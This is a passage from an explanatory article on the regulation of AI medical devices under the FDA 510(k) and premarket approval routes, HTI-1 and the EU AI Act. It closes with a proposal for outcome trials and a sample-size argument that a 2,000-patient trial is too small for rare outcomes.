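Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new prospective trial. The older device may not have had such a trial either. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

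A manufacturer can also give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what the manufacturer may update and how it will test the changes. After release, the manufacturer must report certain malfunctions and injuries. A separate 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, introduced requirements to show doctors the inputs and logic of decision-support tools and how well they work for different groups. But Handler reports that by January 2026 the FDA had signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, leaving more responsibility to developers and hospitals.

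The European Union's AI Act treats AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. Developers must have these systems assessed against the Act's requirements, provide information about how they work and allow for human oversight. These duties are being phased in. European medical device law separately requires a clinical evaluation before sale and surveillance afterwards, but the evaluation need not include a randomised trial.

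Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that none of these rules generally requires registered trials of patient outcomes across different hospitals and groups, which they found missing in their count. They propose tests on varied past data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards.

The last number would be enough for some devices but far too small for others. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial of a tool like the one in Kenya would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to about 0.6%. Few tools are likely to prevent more than two thirds of such failures, so most useful ones would probably fail to show a clear benefit. A regulator could avoid this by basing the size of each trial on how common the outcome is and how large an improvement would matter.
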